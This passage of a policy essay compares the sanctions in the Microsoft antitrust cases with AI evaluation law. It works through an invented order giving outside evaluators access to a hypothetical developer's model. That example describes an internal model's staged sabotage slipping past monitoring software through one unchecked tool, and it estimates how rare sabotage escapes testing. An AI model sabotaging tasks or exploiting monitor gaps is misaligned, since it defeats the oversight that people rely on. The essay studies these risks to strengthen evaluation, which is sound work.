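| Inadequate documents | 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006 | 187 | €280.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Unreasonable royalties | 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007 | 488 | €860 million | About €1.8 million |
| Missing browser screen | May 2011 to July 2012 | About 420 | €561 million | About €1.3 million |

Microsoft paid about €2.2 billion in total, including the original fine of €497 million. The penalty of €1.5 million a day came to about €550 million a year, roughly 5% of Microsoft's annual profit at the time. If weaker competition in server software was worth more than that to Microsoft, paying the penalty was cheaper than complying.

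### Extending the order

The American plaintiffs got the judgments against Microsoft extended because of the documents, rather than fining the company. The extension kept the protocol provisions in force 70% longer than planned.

The settlement allowed only one extension, of up to two years, and only if the court found a pattern of wilful and systematic violations. In practice, Microsoft agreed to the extensions of 2006 and 2009. Only some of the states asked for the disputed extension of January 2008, and the federal government opposed it.

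An extension has some advantages over a fine. Rivals get more time with better documents, and a judge can grant an extension without finding bad intent, as Kollar-Kotelly did. The cost to the company also depends roughly on how much work is left. If 600 employees work on the documents at $200,000 a year each, another year costs Microsoft $120 million, plus the committee's expenses, and Microsoft can avoid further extensions by finishing the work.

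But an extension does not compensate a rival for the years it has already lost, and it helps little if the market has changed in the meantime. It is also a weak threat to a company that benefits from delay, because at worst the company must later do what it should have done already.

### Did the sanctions change anything?

The dates suggest that pressure worked, but they do not clearly show which kind. Microsoft was under pressure in Europe and the United States at the same time, and some of its staff worked on both sets of documents.

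| Date | Pressure | What Microsoft did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2005 | The Commission threatens €2 million a day | Sends a revision with mostly formatting changes, then offers source code |
| Spring 2006 | Detailed European schedule; more than 700 faults open in the US | Starts rewriting the documents; has more than 210 people on the US programme by May |
| July 2006 | €280.5 million fine and threat of €3 million a day | Already has more than 300 people on the European documents; submits 8,500 pages that month and a further version by November |
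| Spring 2007 | Formal accusation of overcharging | Cuts the full royalty for sales in Europe to 1% |
| September 2007 | Microsoft loses its main court case | Replaces the royalty on documents with a €10,000 fee in October |
| January 2008 | US judge extends the judgments | Increases its documentation staff from 630 to 750 by June |

The threat of a daily penalty achieved little until Microsoft also had a detailed schedule. Microsoft had already assigned hundreds of people to the work by the time the Commission announced the fine in July 2006, so the fine itself cannot explain the increase in staff, though the expectation of it may.

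The €899 million fine could not have improved Microsoft's prices, because the Commission imposed it four months after accepting them. It could only deter future violations by Microsoft and other companies. Any deterrent effect it had was not enough to prevent the browser failure three years later, though fines don't reliably prevent mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Staff numbers rose again after the extension of January 2008, but they had already been growing for two years. Arnao and colleagues report that they reached 800 by late 2008. The extension probably mattered more for keeping the work going than for any effect on staffing. Without the extra years, the committee could not have found and closed thousands of faults after 2008.

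On this evidence, a sanction works best if it is certain and comes with a precise list of what the company must deliver and when. The size of the fine seems to matter less, as long as it is not trivial.

### What AI law compels

Evaluators who work inside AI companies today are there because the companies invited them. The EU's AI Act is the main law that could give evaluators access without an invitation. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents don't establish whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

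The EU AI Act deals with the objection that defeated the Microsoft trustee. The experts' role comes from legislation, and the AI Office makes the demand for access. The Act does not make the developer pay for the evaluation, so the office must fund it from its own budget and may struggle to match what developers pay their own safety staff.

An evaluator cannot use Article 92 of the EU AI Act to demand access. She has to wait until the AI Office decides to investigate and chooses her. The Act also does not require the office to publish what she finds. Because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, it is uncertain whether the office could demand access to a model that a company uses only internally.

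The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. There is no daily fine, but the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which would probably worry a developer more than a fine.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but its proposal kept the 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models.

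The Code of Practice comes closer to giving outside evaluators regular access. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. They also promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith research.

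Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law, because the fines are for violating the Act. But signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so a broken promise gives the AI Office a good reason to look more closely. Developers also choose their own evaluators, whereas Microsoft could choose only one of the Technical Committee's three members.

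The American state laws only require developers to make statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that barely used outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, a subject on which the EU's position is less clear.

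New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

| Rule | Access for outsiders | Main statements required | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Compelled, but only for the AI Office and experts it appoints | Technical documents, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
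| EU Code of Practice | Promised by signatories, with exceptions | Safety framework, model reports | None of its own |
| California | None | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York | None | Safety framework, incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than Microsoft's penalty for a single day in 2006. A developer with billions in revenue would probably care more about the publicity than the penalty.

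The state laws also have the weakness that the browser case exposed. California forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Microsoft's December 2011 report might well have qualified for that exemption. California can still fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but someone must first discover the failure, and the law gives no outsider the right to check for one.

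## An access order for AI evaluators, worked through

Tarn is an imaginary AI developer, and all the figures about it are invented. It has annual revenue of €2 billion and plans to release a new model in about ten weeks. A regulator orders it to let outside evaluators test the model first. No regulator has issued an order like this. In the Microsoft case, a court took away the European trustee's own powers because they had no legal basis, so this example assumes a law that lets the regulator send in experts with such powers.

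### The clauses

1. Inventory. Within ten business days, Tarn lists every model and version it has trained, stored or used in the past year, including those that only its staff use. For each one it gives the safeguards, the tools the model can use, known incidents and the results of all safety tests. It also hands over the operating records behind the list, since a search of the Windows source code found protocols that hundreds of Microsoft's staff had missed.
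2. Access. Evaluators can read the model's raw reasoning and next-word probabilities, switch off its safeguards and train it further. They can also run their own programs on its internals, on machines that Tarn controls. Because Bell Atlantic could recognise KPMG's test orders, evaluators may open customer accounts that Tarn cannot connect to them.
3. Enough. Evaluators must be able to reproduce three of Tarn's own test results, which they choose, as Epoch AI could not do with o3's mathematics score. They must also be able to run any test 3,000 times. Tarn answers their requests within one business day, or sooner if its own safety staff get faster answers.
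4. Time. Evaluators get an early version for ten business days and then the release version for 20, during which Tarn may not change it. If Tarn misses a deadline, the 20 days grow by the length of the delay. The draft report is due five business days after testing ends, and Tarn can release the model once the regulator has it.
5. Conditions. Tarn may insist on background checks, secure rooms and logins that expire. Any other condition must pass the test in the Commission's 2005 decision, so Tarn has to name a legitimate interest and show that no milder condition would protect it.
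6. Faults. Evaluators log anything that blocks or distorts a test and rate its severity. As with the Technical Committee's issues, only they can close a fault, after checking the fix.
7. Evaluators. The regulator chooses two organisations with no financial ties to Tarn, and Tarn can object only to a conflict of interest. Each organisation repeats a tenth of the other's tests. A fund that developers pay into gives both a fixed fee, so they gain nothing by logging more faults.
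8. Publication. The evaluators control the text. Tarn has five business days to request redactions and must name the harm each passage would cause, a stricter rule than the one METR accepted at Anthropic. A referee appointed by the regulator settles disputes within another five days, and the regulator always gets the full text.
9. Payments. For each business day that Tarn is late, it owes the fund 5% of its average daily revenue, or 20% after release. The payment is automatic, like New York's bill credits, and Tarn can appeal afterwards.
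10. Changes and expiry. Tarn reports any change to the model, its safeguards or its tools before customers get it. Evaluators also keep checking for themselves, because Microsoft did not know that its browser screen had disappeared. The order ends a year after release. The regulator can extend it once, by up to six months, without proving bad intent, as the American judge did with Microsoft.

The order does not specify what happens if the report is unfavorable. The regulator would need a separate power to restrict the model or stop its release.

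### The calendar

| Business day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Tarn delivers its inventory |
| 11–20 | Eight evaluators set up their tests on an early version |
| 21–44 | They test the release version, with four extra days because Tarn misses a deadline |
| 49 | The regulator and Tarn receive the draft report |
| 50 | Tarn releases the model |
| 54 | Tarn asks for nine redactions |
| 59 | The referee decides the one still in dispute |
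| 60 | The evaluators publish their report |
| 95 | Customer accounts reveal a change that Tarn did not report |

Tarn's inventory lists 46 versions. The evaluators compare it with Tarn's register of stored weights, which the company should already have for security reasons. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for signatories to record every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models.

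The register lists 49 versions. Two of the three extra entries are backup copies. The third is a version with further training in programming, which 300 employees use every day. Tarn's staff had left it out because they considered it an office tool. The evaluators add it to their tests.

They could still miss a version like this. Some training methods save only the changes to a model, in a file much smaller than the model itself. If Tarn's register covers only complete sets of weights, it will not list that file. Somebody might spot it in the access logs, but only if they recognise the file's name.

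#### How much testing is enough

The evaluators choose three of Tarn's results to reproduce, and two of them match. In the third, Tarn reported that the model completed 42% of 200 hacking tasks, but the evaluators get 24%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. Tarn's staff gave the model six hours for each task, while the evaluators' setup stopped it after one. When the evaluators also allow six hours, they get 40%. Without this check, they would have reported that the model was much worse at hacking than it is.

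The figure of 3,000 runs comes from a simple rule. If a model does something with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This probability reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs. The same rule applies to reading records. Tarn's evaluators would need about 300 samples from a test, rather than the EU code's minimum of five, to be 95% sure of including an event that happens in one run out of 100.

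The evaluators will probably miss rarer behaviour. If the model sabotages a task once in 20,000 runs, there is an 86% chance that 3,000 runs will include no sabotage. If customers give the model ten million such tasks a month, it would sabotage about 500 of them.

The evaluators also have less time than a determined attacker. The EU code describes one kind of outside threat to developers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Over three months, that group would put in about 600 working days, compared with 240 for eight evaluators with 30 days each.

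#### Faults and the missed deadline

| Severity | Time to fix | Logged | Fixed on time | Fixed late | Open, not yet due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High: a test cannot run or gives a badly wrong result | 2 business days | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium: evaluators can work around it | 5 business days | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Low: minor errors | 10 business days | 21 | 16 | 0 | 5 |

The late fix concerns the version without safeguards. On day 30 it loses the ability to run code, which makes the hacking tests useless. Tarn has until day 32 to restore it but takes until day 36.

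Tarn's average daily revenue is about €5.5 million, so it owes about €274,000 for each of the four days, or €1.1 million in total. The testing period also ends four days later, which delays the release. If the new model would earn €2 million a day, the delay costs Tarn about €8 million, seven times the payment. The extra days are therefore the stronger sanction before release. The daily payment is four times as high after release because there is no longer a release to delay.

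The report lists the seven open faults and explains which results they affect. The log contains only problems that evaluators noticed, so if the version without safeguards had become a little worse at hacking, they might not have reported it.

#### The disputed redaction

Tarn asks the evaluators to remove nine passages. They agree to remove six, which contain working attacks or details of how Tarn trains its models. Tarn withdraws two of the other requests because it cannot name any harm.

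The last passage reports that Tarn's monitoring software missed 31 of 200 staged acts of sabotage by the internal programming model, because the software does not check commands sent through one tool. Tarn argues that an attacker could use this gap. The evaluators reply that the failure rate is one of their main findings. The referee lets them publish the failure rate and its general cause but removes the name of the tool, so readers don't learn how to get past the software.

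The report must also mark which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see, as METR tries to do in its reviews. But the referee can only rule on passages in the draft, and will never see an awkward finding that an evaluator leaves out to avoid an argument.

#### The change after release

Every week, the evaluators use their customer accounts to send the same 400 borderline requests, such as security questions that a student might ask. Nine weeks after release, the refusal rate drops from 92% to 81% because Tarn has loosened a filter that customers complained about. Tarn takes six business days to report the change and owes about €6.6 million.

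The drop is more than four standard errors. The evaluators investigate only differences of at least three standard errors, because the usual threshold of about two would give them two or three false alarms a year. The higher threshold means they would probably miss a drop from 92% to 90%. They also cannot use the customer accounts to detect changes to the internal programming model.

### Ways around the order

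The table lists what a developer might try. "Documented" means that it happened in an antitrust case, not that anyone proved bad intent.

| Tactic | Clause | Test that would detect it | Antitrust | AI evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving a model out of the inventory | 1 | Compare the list with stored weights, computing jobs and access logs | Documented, apparently through oversight | Predicted |
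| Supplying thousands of pages without explanation | 3 | Try to reproduce a result from the documents | Documented | Predicted |
| Giving evaluators a special endpoint | 2 | Send the same requests through customer accounts | A known risk, but not documented | Predicted |
| Delivering late | 4, 6, 9 | Check the times in the fault log | Documented | Predicted |
| Offering too little time | 4 | Count the days on which tests could run | Documented | Already common, though often because of release dates |
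| Demanding too much secrecy | 5, 8 | Have the referee compare each redaction with the harm claimed | Documented in contract terms | Broad redaction rights exist; abuse is only predicted |
| Choosing friendly evaluators | 7 | Have a second organisation repeat some of the tests | Not documented | Predicted |
| Changing the product after approval | 10 | Repeat the same requests every week | Documented, without proof of intent | Predicted |

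Some tests are much stronger than others. A timestamp settles whether a fix was late. A second organisation will expose careless or dishonest testing, but not a blind spot that both organisations share.

### How the order compares with published standards

The EU code already contains several parts of the order. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and an independent evaluator is someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its safety case must update its report to the AI Office before customers get the new version. The AI Office receives these reports with no redactions except those required by national security law.

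The code goes further than the order on access after release. The copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page requires developers to give some evaluators free access at that stage, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, while Tarn's evaluators have only customer accounts. But the code normally lets a developer delay publication of these later findings for up to 30 business days, while the order allows ten. The code also lets developers choose their own evaluators and has nothing like the order's fault log or automatic payments.

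It also leaves the depth of access open. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has a similar gap. Charnock and colleagues describe it as requiring "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluators are testing. Tarn and its evaluators could argue for weeks about what is sufficient. The requirement to reproduce three results does not settle every such argument, but both sides can see whether Tarn has met it.

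The most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best that evaluators achieve today. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The order is roughly at this level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions. The order cannot do that, because a small file of changes could escape the inventory. Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

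They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Such a rule would improve the order. If Tarn loosens a filter, the old report should immediately carry a warning, even before anyone has tested the model again. METR's promise about its review of Anthropic's February report was milder. It said it would publish another review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

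The developers' own industry body is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". It distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether the developer did its own tests properly, from robustness assessments, which test the developer's safety claims by other methods. Tarn's evaluators do both, because if they only repeated Tarn's tests, they would also repeat its mistakes.

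None of these documents makes evaluators' results comparable. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant to help. AISI, the British member of this network of nine countries and the EU, expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. If Tarn's two organisations both followed it, the regulator could more easily tell whether a disagreement was about the model or the method. But the guidance does not oblige developers to give evaluators access.

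### Would the cost favour large developers?

Compulsory outside testing was arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the EU code, according to the think tank interface, which supported it against growing opposition from industry. Cost is one of the stronger arguments against it. A rough budget for Tarn's order might be:

- €720,000 for eight evaluators, at €2,000 a day for 45 days each, including preparation and writing
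- €400,000 for computing power
- €120,000 for the referee and for checking the inventory
- €360,000 for the time of Tarn's own staff

The total of €1.6 million is 0.08% of Tarn's annual revenue, but it would be 8% for a start-up with revenue of €20 million. The delay would also hurt the start-up more. Testing the release version and writing the draft take five weeks, about a tenth of the time the start-up has left if it has enough cash for a year.

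A shared fund removes most of the direct cost. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into one, which would also make evaluators less dependent on the company they are testing. Suppose ten orders a year cost the fund €12.4 million, and developers with combined revenue of €24.8 billion contribute in proportion to revenue. Each pays 0.05%, so Tarn pays €1 million and the start-up €10,000. The start-up must still provide staff time worth €360,000, or 1.8% of its revenue.

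The best protection for small developers is to apply the order only to the most capable models. The EU code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But its drafters warned that the law's threshold for presuming a model risky, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The number of orders also determines how many evaluators are needed. Ten developers with three major releases each would need 30 orders a year. If each order takes eight people 45 days, that is work for about 54 full-time specialists. Three hundred orders would require about 540 specialists, and a start-up might wait months for its turn. A regulator that uses the order too widely would harm small developers through these delays, even if the testing were free.

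The objection is still partly right, because a start-up that builds one of the most capable models would find the order harder to bear than Tarn does. But a cheap version of that model can do as much damage as an expensive one, so the regulator should offer the start-up money and staff rather than a shorter test.

### Would wider access lead to theft or misuse?

Giving more people access to the weights raises the risk of a leak, but the order adds few people. Suppose 400 of Tarn's employees already have access and four of the eight evaluators need it. Even if each of those four is five times as likely as an employee to cause a leak, the risk rises by only 5%.

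The four also don't need to be able to copy the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe an arrangement in which evaluators run any process they like on a model without copying its weights, by sending in a program and getting back the measurements. Tlaie and Farrell considered work at the developer's premises preferable but not yet feasible. Their view of its feasibility already looks dated, since METR's staff now have office space at Anthropic.

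The more ordinary danger is a stolen password or an account that nobody closes. Hurel and colleagues found that both increase the risk from every type of access. They recommend physical security keys, rooms from which nobody can export data, and a check of the evaluators' security before they start. Tarn could demand all of these measures without shortening the test.

Misuse is harder to prevent, because the evaluators will have a version of the model that helps with cyberattacks. Tarn can confine that version to a closed network and record what the evaluators do with it. But the EU code forbids developers to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. So the referee should keep the recordings and show them to Tarn's security staff only if there are signs of a breach. Misuse would then take longer to notice. If the model were dangerous enough, Tarn would have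 a reasonable case for live monitoring by a security firm that has no contact with the people who train Tarn's models.
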